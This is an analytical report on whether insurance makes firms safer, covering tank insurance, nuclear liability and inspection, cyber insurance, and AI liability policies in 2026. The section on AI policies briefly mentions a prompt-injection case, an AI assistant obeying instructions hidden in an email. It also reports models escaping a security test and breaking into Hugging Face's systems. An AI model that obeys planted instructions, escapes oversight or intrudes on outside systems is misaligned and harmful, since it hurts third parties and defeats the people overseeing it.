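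Pricing is also harder. A leaking tank has a known location and an average cleanup cost of about $125,000, and insurers can judge much of the risk from its age and material. Slow pollution of a river may have many sources, and insurers may refuse to cover long-term ecological damage they cannot value. Gen Re's *Mandating Environmental Pollution Liability Insurance in China* listed how to underwrite gradual pollution among the main questions local insurers still had to answer. Under the regulation it described, insurers would have to assess each firm's environmental risk before setting its premium, much as American tank insurers already did.

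### A tank owner's stake

The stake formula shows why Michigan's switch could make small stations more careful than they would have been without insurance. Yin and colleagues estimate that an owner with three single-walled, 25-year-old tanks would pay about $2,700, mostly in interest, to replace them a year early, and would save about $3,300 in premiums. If new tanks cut the yearly chance of a $125,000 leak by four percentage points, and the private policy has a $5,000 deductible, the insurer's expected payments fall by $4,800. The lower premium passes 69 per cent of that saving to the owner (t = 0.69).

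| Owner | Stake | Yearly benefit of new tanks | Replaces them now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 in assets, no cover | $50,000 | $2,000 | No |
| $50,000 in assets, state fund with no deductible | $0 | $0 | No |
| $50,000 in assets, private insurance | $87,500 | $3,500 | Yes |
| $10 million in assets, no cover | $125,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| $10 million in assets, private insurance | $87,500 | $3,500 | Yes |

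Private insurance raises the small owner's stake above the owner's total assets and lowers the large owner's stake. The four-point fall in risk is an invented figure, but the insured owner would replace the tanks even if the fall were smaller, because the premium saving alone exceeds the cost of replacement. The small uninsured owner would replace them only if the fall were greater than 5.4 points.

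Nearly all of this incentive comes from risk-based pricing. If the insurer had ignored the tanks' age and material and instead raised a $3,000 premium by 20 per cent for five years after a leak, the owner would have repaid only $3,000 of the $120,000 the insurer paid. With the $5,000 deductible, a leak would have cost the owner $8,000, and new tanks would have been worth $320 a year to the owner.

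## Nuclear liability insurance and plant inspection

Unlike Michigan's tank insurers, who could learn from thousands of leaks, the insurers that considered covering the first American nuclear power plants in the 1950s had no serious accidents to learn from. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the federal regulator, that the risk was unattractive because an accident was improbable but could cause enormous damage, and only a few reactors would share the cost. Insurers could not calculate premiums from past losses, so they had to rely on judgement.

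In 1956 a group of insurers pooled their money and offered $60 million of liability cover. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million, but a bad accident could still have exhausted the pool. Power companies and their suppliers told Congress they would probably stay out of nuclear power unless it limited their liability.

### The Price-Anderson Act

In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to show that they could pay $60 million in damages. They have always done this by buying insurance. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the Act capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. The operator's cover also protects the companies that design, supply or maintain the plant, so victims can claim from the operator without suing each company. Since 1966, victims of the most serious accidents have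 not had to prove that anyone was at fault.

In 1975 Congress added a second layer of cover, which operators pay for only after an accident. If the damage exceeds the private insurance, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to a maximum per reactor that was originally $5 million. By 1982 there were enough reactors for the second layer to replace the government's promise to large plants.

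According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site now needs $500 million of private liability insurance. The second layer can raise about $158 million from each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion in total, and a court can add a 5 per cent surcharge. Together the layers provide more than $16 billion. If the damage exceeds that, Congress must consider further relief, but the operators owe nothing more.

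The table applies these rules to accidents of different sizes.

| Harm to the public | Private insurance pays | Owners pay, per reactor | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | $0 | $0 |
| $2 billion | $500 million | $16 million | $0 |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | $0 |
| $200 billion | $500 million | $166 million | $184 billion |

The accident in the last row is roughly the size of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which caused more than $200 billion in damage. A company whose only reactor caused a $10 billion accident would pay 1 per cent of the damages itself, plus any increase in its insurance premium. Other reactor owners would pay 94 per cent.

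### How the liability insurer inspects and prices plants

The 1956 pool became American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), an association of insurance companies and the only seller of nuclear liability insurance in the United States. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, the association employs engineers who inspect the sites it covers, recommend ways to prevent or limit losses, and gather information for pricing.

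ANI's inspectors aim to prevent claims and to make sure that ANI can defend itself against any it receives, according to Seth Breitmaier, an engineering director at ANI, on *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast from the insurance broker WTW. They check fire protection, emergency plans, waste handling, and how the site monitors groundwater and releases of radioactive material. They also check how the site measures workers' exposure to radiation, because ANI insures operators against claims by contractors' employees.

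Many of these checks concern everyday exposure, which makes sense given what ANI has paid for. By the end of 2018 it had spent about $522 million on 243 alleged incidents, and only $71 million of that went on the country's worst nuclear accident. ANI's policies stay in force until someone cancels them, so it may have to pay claims over a worker's exposure decades earlier, much as asbestos insurers did. Accurate radiation records help it defeat unfounded claims, though they don't by themselves make anyone safer.

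Trout explains that the inspections determine a site's engineering rating factor, which can add a surcharge to its premium. The number of people living nearby also affects the price, and valuable property nearby, such as a data centre, can too.

These premiums are small for a power company. The average site paid about $1.5 million in 2025, so a hypothetical 20 per cent surcharge would add $300,000 a year. The average American reactor has a capacity of about 1,000 megawatts. If electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour, a one-day shutdown costs the owner nearly $1 million in sales.

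ANI also rewards safety through refunds, but these depend on the whole industry's record. It puts about 75 per cent of each premium into a reserve for losses and returns part of the money after ten years. Suppose one site prevents a $10 million claim, and ANI returns the entire saving in equal shares to 56 sites, the number operating in 2020. That site receives about $180,000, so its premium pass-through (t) from the refund is only 0.02.

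ANI's power to refuse cover probably matters more than its prices. An operator cannot run a plant without proof that it can pay for an accident, and ANI is the only liability insurer it can approach. Breitmaier says that ANI does not "rubber-stamp" new policies and that it expects the licence holder to fix any problems ANI's inspectors find.

### The operators' safety body and property insurer

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. ANI's insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs eventually reached about $71 million, well within the private liability cover, so other operators did not have to contribute.

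Cleaning up the plant took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly 14 times as much. Liability insurance does not pay for damage to the operator's own plant. The regulator was concerned that operators might not be able to afford such a cleanup, so it began to require property insurance as well. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the operators, now provides this cover.

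| | Liability cover | Property cover |
|---|---|---|
| What it pays for | Harm to the public | Stabilising and cleaning up the plant |
| Insurer | ANI, made up of insurance companies | NEIL, owned by operators |
| Amount required | $500 million per site, plus the second layer | At least $1.06 billion per site |
| What operators may owe after a loss | Up to about $166 million per reactor | Up to ten times their yearly premium |

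NEIL has never used its right to demand ten times the yearly premium, according to the credit rating agency AM Best. NEIL too uses nuclear engineers to help its members prevent losses.

The accident also led operators to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. INPO inspects plants, shares good practice and grades each plant's performance. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when setting property premiums, so a plant with a better grade can pay less. INPO normally keeps its grades private, so outsiders can't easily work out how much a better grade lowers the premium.

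INPO can also put pressure on a company's managers directly. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites a case from Joseph Rees's 1996 book *Hostages of Each Other*. After a power company ignored its warnings, INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the federal regulator. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. A higher insurance premium could hardly have affected them as much.

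### Whether insurance made plants safer

American plants have become safer since Three Mile Island. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* reports that every performance measure used by INPO and the regulator improved over 20 years, and that the risks estimated by the regulator's models fell by a factor of three to seven. NEI represents the industry, but the country has also had no comparable accident since 1979. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from insurance.

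*Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) links liability and property premiums to measures of plant safety. Gudgel's earlier dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), concludes that insurance can improve safety in firms that use new technologies. Trout cites the dissertation's finding that ANI's engineering ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and an INPO safety index. This correlation suggests that ANI can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, which is necessary for risk-based pricing, but it does not show that any plant improved because of its rating. ANI also follows the work of the regulator and INPO, so its ratings may partly repeat their findings.

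Trout also argues that insurers judged the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while an official report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. However, premiums include a margin for uncertainty, so they can overstate the risk insurers expect. At the insurers' rate, today's 94 operating reactors would have a serious accident about every four years. That rate may have suited the plants of the 1970s, but it looks far too high for the decades since. Even a perfect estimate for the whole industry would not help an operator decide which equipment to replace.

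The federal regulator is more likely than ANI to have caused some of the improvement. It can order a plant to make changes or shut down, and after Fukushima it required American plants to add new protections. ANI's premiums did not change in response to Fukushima, and they rose only modestly after Three Mile Island. ANI may have pressed for improvements through its inspections, but its prices gave operators little new reason to make them.

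Operators also had good reason to protect their own plants. The owner of a wrecked reactor loses the reactor and years of electricity sales, even if it owes the public nothing. Property insurance could weaken this motive, because NEIL pays much of the cleanup cost. NEIL's inspections and its use of INPO grades may offset that effect.

The second layer of liability cover gives each operator a financial interest in its competitors' safety. A company with 20 reactors could owe about $3.2 billion, before any surcharge, for an accident at another company's plant, so it has good reason to support strict inspections of every plant. Operators also share smaller liability losses, since ANI passed 27 per cent of its risk to NEIL in 2019.

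But shared liability probably wasn't the main reason operators founded INPO. In 1979 an operator could owe only $5 million per reactor for another company's accident. Operators had more to fear from the public and the regulator turning against nuclear power, which could have closed all their plants. Trout likewise attributes the industry's success at policing itself to peer pressure, the threat of regulation and the operators' shared dependence on public trust. The second layer may have strengthened peer pressure later, as the amount each operator could owe grew.

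No one has measured how much each of these influences contributed. Every large commercial reactor has had to carry liability cover, so researchers have no uninsured American plants for comparison. There is also no published estimate of how much safer a plant becomes after ANI adds a surcharge or NEIL raises its premium. One possible test would use the 1988 law that raised the most an operator could owe for an accident from $5 million to $63 million per reactor. If shared liability encourages operators to police one another, owners of many reactors should have pushed harder for inspections after it passed than owners of one. Serious accidents are too rare to test this, so researchers would have to use smaller failures or inspection results.

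### Whether the liability cap weakens care

Critics regard the cap as a subsidy because operators don't have to pay for the worst accidents they might cause. *How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry*, a law journal article, points out that Congress intended the Act as a temporary measure to help the industry start. The Act was still in force three decades later, and Congress has since extended it to 2065. The free-market institute AIER (2026) calls such protection "special government favor" and would let the market determine insurance and safety.

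The stake formula shows how the Act could reduce care. Suppose a power company has $20 billion in other assets, and a precaution would halve a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $200 billion accident. Without the Act or insurance, the company could lose the $20 billion, so the precaution is worth $1 million a year to it. Under the Act, the company owes $166 million after the accident. If the company also pays back a tenth of the insurer's $500 million payment through its premium, its stake is $216 million and the precaution is worth about $11,000 a year. These figures leave out the loss of the plant, which gives the company a separate reason for care.

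Most of that reduction comes from sharing the cost with other operators. A $10 billion accident is below the cap, but the company would directly pay only $100 million of it. Removing the cap would make operators responsible for the full cost of the largest accidents, but each would still pay only a small share if they kept splitting the cost equally.

Trout, who proposes a similar scheme for AI developers, replies that bankruptcy limits liability even without a cap, so a cap does little harm if it is well above what the company could pay and the law requires insurance. Trout also suggests that raising a cap far beyond $200 billion would reduce risky activity more than it would improve care. The bankruptcy argument is most convincing for a company whose only valuable asset is the reactor, and less so for a large power company, which could pay far more than the $166 million it owes under the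 Act.

Regulation can replace some of the missing incentive. AIER itself complains that federal safety standards have led to "costly overdesign", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the cap has left plants too dangerous. The cap may have affected the number of reactors built more than their safety, because many companies had said they would not enter the industry without it.

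## Cyber insurance and the security of insured firms

American Nuclear Insurers can send engineers to each of the few dozen sites it covers. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) reports that cyber insurers had at least four million American policyholders by 2020, twice as many as four years earlier. Most of those firms fill in a questionnaire instead of being inspected.

Cyber insurance combines liability cover with cover for the firm's own losses. If criminals steal a retailer's customer records, the insurer pays the damages and legal costs the retailer owes to its customers. It may also pay for investigators, income lost while systems are down, and a ransom. Much of the evidence covers both kinds of loss together.

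### What the government hoped for in 2012

In October 2012 the US government invited about 60 insurers, risk managers, security experts, academics and officials to a workshop near Washington to find out what was holding back the cyber insurance market. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012), cyber insurance was attractive because insurers might base premiums on how well each firm protected itself, which would spread good precautions without new regulation.

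Officials hoped that cyber insurance would work like fire insurance. Fire insurers had identified precautions, such as sprinklers, that became conditions for both insurance and building permits. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that officials thought insurers were better placed than the government to find digital equivalents. Insurers would learn from claims which security tools worked and could offer discounts for using them. They could also revise their policies every year, while a single regulation might take many years to pass.

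The workshop's participants already saw obstacles. Insurers had good data on leaks of personal information, because state laws, beginning with California's in 2002, required firms to disclose them, but firms could keep most other attacks secret. There was also no agreed standard for comparing firms' security.

Progress was slow. In 2016 a witness who had worked on the department's inquiry told the US House of Representatives that insurers might one day find the equivalent of sprinklers but were "not there yet". In 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, was still discussing how a shared database of incidents might help (*Cybersecurity Insurance*). Congress did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks until 2022.

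### Pricing by revenue and sector

Schwarcz and Wolff report that most insurers price cover by a firm's revenue and industry. Insurers also ask dozens of questions about security, but even honest answers can be misleading. A firm may encrypt its data badly, or require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) but forget to apply it to some old accounts. Finding such gaps takes technical experts and extensive testing. Insurers have also avoided more intrusive checks because brokers and customers dislike them, and customers can easily move to a less demanding competitor.

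Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, compared insurers' application forms with established security standards. The forms covered some controls reasonably well but others too little, including how a firm governs its security and how it would recover from an attack.

Insurers could still learn from the forms by checking which applicants later made claims. Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at RAND, complained that insurers were not combining application and claims data, according to Insurance Times' *Combining application and claims data can help insurers identify the best security controls*. Even a thorough analysis would go out of date because criminals look for ways around new defences, a problem that fire insurers don't face with sprinklers.

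A hypothetical example shows how this pricing can weaken a firm's incentive to invest in security. A solvent firm has a 5 per cent yearly chance of a breach that would cost $2 million. Multi-factor authentication on every account would cost $40,000 a year and cut the chance to 2 per cent. Without insurance, the system would save the firm an average of $60,000 a year in breach losses, so the firm would install it. With a $100,000 deductible, ample cover and a premium that depends only on revenue and sector (t = 0), the firm would save an average of $3,000 a year. Unless it feared uninsured costs such as lost customers, it would have no financial reason to install the system.

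### Losses that hit many customers at once

Losses are correlated when one event can cause many of them at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 2 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million claim.

| Cause of the claims | Average claims per year | A typical year | The worst year in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attacks on each customer | 20 | Between 15 and 25 claims | About 30 claims |
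| One failure at a supplier that all of them use | 20 | No claims | 1,000 claims, or $1 billion |

The average cost is $20 million a year in both cases. An insurer that collects $40 million a year in premiums can comfortably pay for separate attacks, but the supplier's failure would cost it 25 years of premiums. Selling more policies makes losses from separate attacks steadier but doesn't help with the supplier's failure. A home insurer can spread its hurricane risk by covering houses in different regions. A cyber insurer has less room to do this, because firms in every country and industry depend on the same few operating systems and cloud companies.

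Participants in the 2012 workshop called this danger a "cyber hurricane" and discussed whether the government should share the largest losses, as it does for terrorism. Without a clear promise of government support, many insurers have limited how much cyber cover they sell. Some also exclude attacks by foreign states or on critical infrastructure.

These limits leave the policyholder with part of the loss, which would normally encourage more care. But a retailer can do little about a flaw in its cloud provider's software beyond keeping backups and planning for a failure. The provider could prevent the flaw, but the retailer's premium gives the provider no reason to. An insurer could influence the provider by suing it after a claim, but according to the department's report, cloud companies typically refuse to accept liability for lost data, even when they are responsible.

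### The ransomware surge and required controls

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment to release them. Many also steal data and threaten to publish it. Early cyber insurance policies had focused on data leaks and the resulting lawsuits, so insurers' past claims were a poor guide to ransomware. Ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, and Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

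As in the liability crisis of the 1980s, a general rise in premiums did not reward safer firms. It could make a firm more careful mainly by leading it to buy less insurance.

Insurers also became stricter about whom they would cover. Trout reports that they came to agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that monitors computers for signs of an intruder). Refusing to insure firms that lack these controls can work where a discount would not. In the earlier example, the firm must either install multi-factor authentication or bear the whole $2 million risk itself. If it bears the risk, installing the control is worthwhile anyway, so the insurer does not need to calculate the right discount.

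Such a requirement may only restore the care that insurance removed. It makes a firm more careful than it would be without insurance only if the firm underestimates the danger or could not pay for the harm, and still wants the policy, perhaps because a large customer insists on it. Many firms may well have underestimated ransomware in 2019, since their insurers did.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness with making multi-factor authentication standard. Software suppliers and regulators were promoting it too, so its spread alone does not show how much insurers contributed. Insurers may also have made attacks more profitable. An insurer saves money by paying a ransom that costs less than rebuilding a firm's systems, but the payment helps finance attacks on other firms.

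### Evidence that the controls prevent attacks

Some of the best evidence on security precautions comes from an official Israeli survey of firms' defences and any attacks on them. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022) analysed the answers of 993 firms, 46 per cent of which had suffered an incident in the previous year. Among firms with substantial revenue and many workers, but little online presence and no high-risk business, four basic precautions cut the estimated chance of an incident from 69 to 21 per cent.

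Firms often improve their security after an attack, which can make precautions look useless or even harmful. To deal with this, a later version of the analysis used firms' answers about a cybersecurity directive as an instrumental variable. Cohen and Dehejia used the same method to study compulsory motor insurance. The later version still found that precautions reduced incidents. The figures depend on what firms knew and were willing to report. Poorly defended firms may not notice an attack, so the true benefit could be larger.

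The insurance industry's data also favour basic precautions, but the companies that analyse them have a commercial interest. In 2023 Marsh McLennan, a broker that arranges cyber insurance, compared its American and Canadian customers' answers about their security with its records of claims, as Computer Weekly reported. The records ran from November 2020 to November 2021 and included warnings of possible claims that led to no insured loss, according to Taylor Fry's *Effective cyber hygiene*. The control most strongly associated with fewer incidents was hardening, which means setting up servers, software and other equipment securely instead of leaving the default settings.

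The study compared customers with one another, so firms that hardened their systems may also have had better staff or larger security budgets. Marsh McLennan also benefits if customers believe the controls insurers want will protect them. Its cyber practice leader said the results would help firms present themselves well to insurers.

The broker's 2025 report stressed that firms must configure controls properly and install them throughout the organisation, according to Insurance Portal's *cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks*. That weakens the case for using a questionnaire only to find out whether a firm has a control.

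Woods and Seymour (2023), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed academic studies and industry reports on which security measures work. They found that the most effective was attack surface management, which means finding and reducing the systems an attacker could reach, followed by installing security updates quickly. Both worked for Coalition, a cyber insurer, and Woods was also at the University of Edinburgh. An outsider can partly check both measures by scanning a firm's systems over the internet, so the result suits insurers that promote scanning. The finding shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but it should be independently confirmed.

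All this evidence is about whether precautions work. It doesn't show whether insurers' requirements led firms to adopt precautions they would otherwise have skipped. A good test would follow similar firms whose insurers introduced the same requirement at different times. It would count attacks instead of claims, since a higher deductible can reduce claims without preventing attacks.

There are also signs of moral hazard. Some companies facing high cyber risk strengthen their defences, while others buy insurance and build up cash, so insurance may partly replace security spending. But companies choose their own response, and those that buy insurance may differ in other ways. In the theoretical model in *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, insurance usually reduces prevention but increases companies' efforts to limit damage after a breach.

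### Lawyers and the secrecy of investigations

The most damaging evidence against cyber insurers concerns what happens after an attack. A firm that has just been attacked needs to know how the criminals got in. But in an American lawsuit, lawyers for the people affected can usually demand relevant documents, and a report listing the firm's mistakes would help them prove negligence. California's privacy law allows damages of $100 to $750 per affected person, as Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* explains, so a breach affecting 100,000 Californians could cost between $10 million and $75 million.

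Lawyers can sometimes keep such a report secret. American law protects many communications between lawyers and the experts who help them give legal advice, as well as material that lawyers prepare for an expected lawsuit. The lawyer therefore hires the investigators, joins their important calls with the client, and decides who may see the results. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods held 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others to learn how this affects security.

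None of the 23 breach lawyers in the study always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. The practice spread after a court refused in 2020 to protect a report on a breach at the bank Capital One from disclosure. One lawyer obtained written reports in about three-quarters of cases before the ruling and in at most a quarter afterwards. Another explained that if the forensics team recommends nine improvements and the client makes only three, the list could become evidence after the next attack. A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want a report to describe a server as vulnerable.

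Insurers helped build this system. Under many policies, customers are supposed to call a hotline after an attack, which often connects them directly to a law firm. The lawyer then usually recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list. Woods and colleagues found that four law firms held 38 per cent of the places on the lists that 24 insurers published. Lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to avoid written reports.

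Insurers had a financial reason to put lawyers in charge. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 estimate that legal costs averaged $1.07 million per breached firm, compared with $990,000 for detection and forensic investigation and $170,000 for notifying victims. An insurer can save money by making a lawsuit against the firm harder to win, even though this doesn't make another attack less likely.

Secrecy also deprives insurers of the information that was supposed to make them good regulators. One of the largest American cyber insurers sees an investigator's report in fewer than 5 per cent of its claims. In anaesthesia, by contrast, researchers used insurers' files to learn which mistakes were killing patients and which monitors could give warning. A cyber insurer's file may show what an attack cost but not which missing precaution allowed it.

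Lawyers and investigators disagree about how much this harms security. Many lawyers said that they could pass on recommendations by telephone or in a memo, and some complained that investigators' lists were generic or advertised further services. Investigators replied that a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block is too long to read out to a client, and that an IT department with no written report finds it harder to get money for improvements. Both groups have an interest in the answer. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common a practice is or measure its effect on later attacks.

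Insurance is only one cause of this secrecy. Lawyers who worked independently of insurers gave similar advice, and an uninsured firm would also want to hide its mistakes from people suing it. Liability creates the motive for secrecy, and insurers have made a secretive response routine for firms that might not otherwise have hired a specialist lawyer.

The same system also has benefits. Insurers negotiate prices in advance, typically at a discount of about 30 per cent, and choose investigators and lawyers who have worked together before. A small firm with no plan of its own can therefore get help quickly, which may limit the harm to its customers. Woods and colleagues conclude that insurance has probably improved planning for attacks, though it has made learning from them harder.

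They suggest that insurers could request written reports on minor incidents that are unlikely to reach court. A broader reform would protect investigators' reports in lawsuits but require firms to disclose the technical facts. Trout, who defends regulation by insurance, agrees that lawyers have sometimes hampered learning in this way. He thinks only public policy, such as disclosure rules and clearer liability, can fix the problem.

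Insurers in other lines have also managed lawsuits more actively than conduct. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found that insurers selling directors' and officers' policies rarely monitored how companies were run, and the customer who sent back an insurer's recommendations had the same worry as a breached firm's lawyer. In *Legal Intermediaries* (2015), Shauhin Talesh argued that insurers covering employers against claims such as discrimination treated discrimination law mainly as a financial risk, and taught employers to adopt policies and keep records that would make claims easier to defend. Talesh did not measure whether discrimination became more or less common, and a good complaints procedure can protect workers as well as the employer. But the procedure helps the insurer in court even if it doesn't change how managers treat their staff.

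### The case for cyber insurers

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham describe cyber insurance as a thriving $16.5 billion market in the United States alone, and expect AI insurance to develop similarly. Abraham is also a leading sceptic of regulation by insurance. The two positions are compatible because insurance can protect firms from financial loss without making them safer.

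Trout judges insurers' pricing by their loss ratios, meaning claims as a percentage of premiums. Insurers usually aim for 40 to 60 per cent. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses worldwide, yet American cyber insurers' loss ratio that year was only 32.4 per cent. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no large rise in premiums.

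Cyber insurers' loss ratio was low in 2017 partly because some of the largest losses from the NotPetya attack fell on property insurers. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies.

Trout attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 largely to the pandemic, when the sudden move to home working created new weaknesses and criminals exploited people's fear. Loss ratios and premiums later returned to their earlier levels, which supports the idea that the shock was temporary. But Schwarcz and Wolff say the surge in ransomware claims began in 2019, before the lockdowns, so the pandemic cannot explain all of it. Higher prices and narrower cover certainly could have helped loss ratios recover, and stricter requirements may have helped too.

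Whether the market is young, as defenders add, depends on when one dates its start. Tyler Moore, a computer scientist at the 2012 workshop, traced the first policies to the late 1970s, while Woods and colleagues date separate cyber policies from about 2000 and their rapid growth from 2016. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the infrastructure to verify what customers told insurers.

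Trout is more optimistic about verification. Some insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and get information from the cloud companies that host them, instead of relying on a yearly form. An insurer can then warn a customer about a dangerous flaw within days, or refuse to renew the policy if the customer ignores the warning. Outside scans can miss things such as whether staff could restore the firm's files from backups, but access through a cloud company could reveal more.

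These methods could make a firm's premium depend more on its precautions, although Trout concedes that the market's overall profitability is weak evidence of how accurately insurers price each customer.

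## AI liability insurance on sale in 2026

Insurers removed computer-related losses from their general policies before they built a large market in separate cyber cover. They are now doing much the same with AI, but faster. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study in which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND read the documents insurers file with state regulators. They found that some insurers exclude AI, some explicitly cover it, and most don't mention it. The same insurer may do all three in different kinds of policy.

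### Policies that exclude AI

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that most American general liability policies are based on. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). ISO defines generative AI as a model trained on data that can create content or responses. A chatbot clearly qualifies, but courts may have to decide whether a camera system that passes or rejects parts on a production line creates a "response".

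*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower versions that ISO also wrote. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. CG 35 08 applies to cover for products and completed work.

The insurer W. R. Berkley went further, with an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. As CSIS points out, an insurer could invoke that wording when a claimant merely alleges that AI was involved. Berkley's specialty form also applies to lawsuits against managers, so an executive could lose cover for claims that they exaggerated what the company's AI can do or failed to disclose that the company uses AI.

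More than 60 insurers, including Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway, filed for AI exclusions in 2026. By April, state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Insurers may not use the exclusions they have permission to use, and AIG said it had no current plans to. ISO's forms appear in more than 80 per cent of American property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted these particular exclusions. Carrier Management (2026) reports that their use may not become clear until customers renew their policies. The filings alone don't establish that insurers are "regulating by withdrawal", as CSIS describes it, though that description may prove correct.

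A table by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, 9 as limited and 13 as available. These counts can overstate how far insurers have withdrawn, because a business needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss. For example, the table lists cover for a privacy breach involving AI as available under cyber insurance, and cover for discrimination by an AI hiring tool as available under employment practices insurance.

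An insurer can also cover AI losses but set a much lower limit on them. Under a hypothetical $10 million policy with a $500,000 limit for AI losses, the firm would bear $4.5 million of a $5 million AI claim.

An exclusion cannot cause moral hazard, because the firm bears the loss itself. But it gives the insurer no reason to inspect the firm's AI, and it applies equally to firms that test their systems thoroughly and firms that don't. A very broad exclusion may encourage a firm to keep poor records of where it uses AI, since detailed records could help the insurer refuse a claim.

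### Policies that say nothing about AI

Lawyers and insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes AI. RAND identified silent policies by elimination and concluded that they were the largest group. A customer with such a policy may be covered, but is more likely to have a dispute with the insurer.

The dispute is often about how to classify the loss. If a lawyer files a document citing a court case that an AI system invented, the client may have a claim for professional negligence. If criminals hide instructions in an email and the law firm's AI assistant follows them, the firm may have a cyber claim. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM on four situations that could lead to AI losses: a payment fraud using a faked voice or video, a data breach, a faulty output that harms someone else, and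 a failure at an AI supplier. AXA XL and S-RM explain that these would involve different policies but don't specify which policy would pay for each.

Definitions written for people can also leave gaps in coverage. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review written with input from about 700 security chiefs then advised them to check how their policies defined a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy might not cover what an AI agent does on its own. Verisk had already confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for such agents.

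In a report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimated that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent policies and that nobody had priced it. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it benefits if firms worry about their existing policies. But the reinsurance broker Lockton Re made the same point about pricing, writing that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

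A silent policy can therefore weaken a firm's incentive to make its AI safe. If the insurer doesn't ask about AI, a firm that spends $100,000 on testing its system pays the same premium as before, unless it is large enough for experience rating to lower its premium later. Insurers may also know too little to ask the right questions. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, the organisers found that most answers were based on opinion, because insurers collected little information about how their customers used AI.

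### Policies that cover AI by name

A few insurers and specialist firms sell insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. The table combines information from CSIS, Hinton, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares the public descriptions of 26 policies, additions and exclusions.

| Product | Launched | Main customers | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
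| Munich Re aiSure | 2018 | Firms that build or use AI | An AI system that performs below an agreed level |
| AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy | October 2024 | Firms that build or run their own generative AI | Tampered training data, use of data without the rights to it, breaches of the EU's AI Act |
| Armilla | April 2025 | Firms that build or use AI | Poor performance, false outputs, breaches of regulations |
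| AIUC | July 2025 | Firms that build or use AI agents | Harm from failures of AI agents |
| Testudo | January 2026 | Medium-sized and large firms that use generative AI | Lawsuits over the firm's use of AI |

AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover per customer and Armilla up to $25 million. These limits would be ample for many deployers, but small for a bank or hospital group that used the same faulty system at every site.

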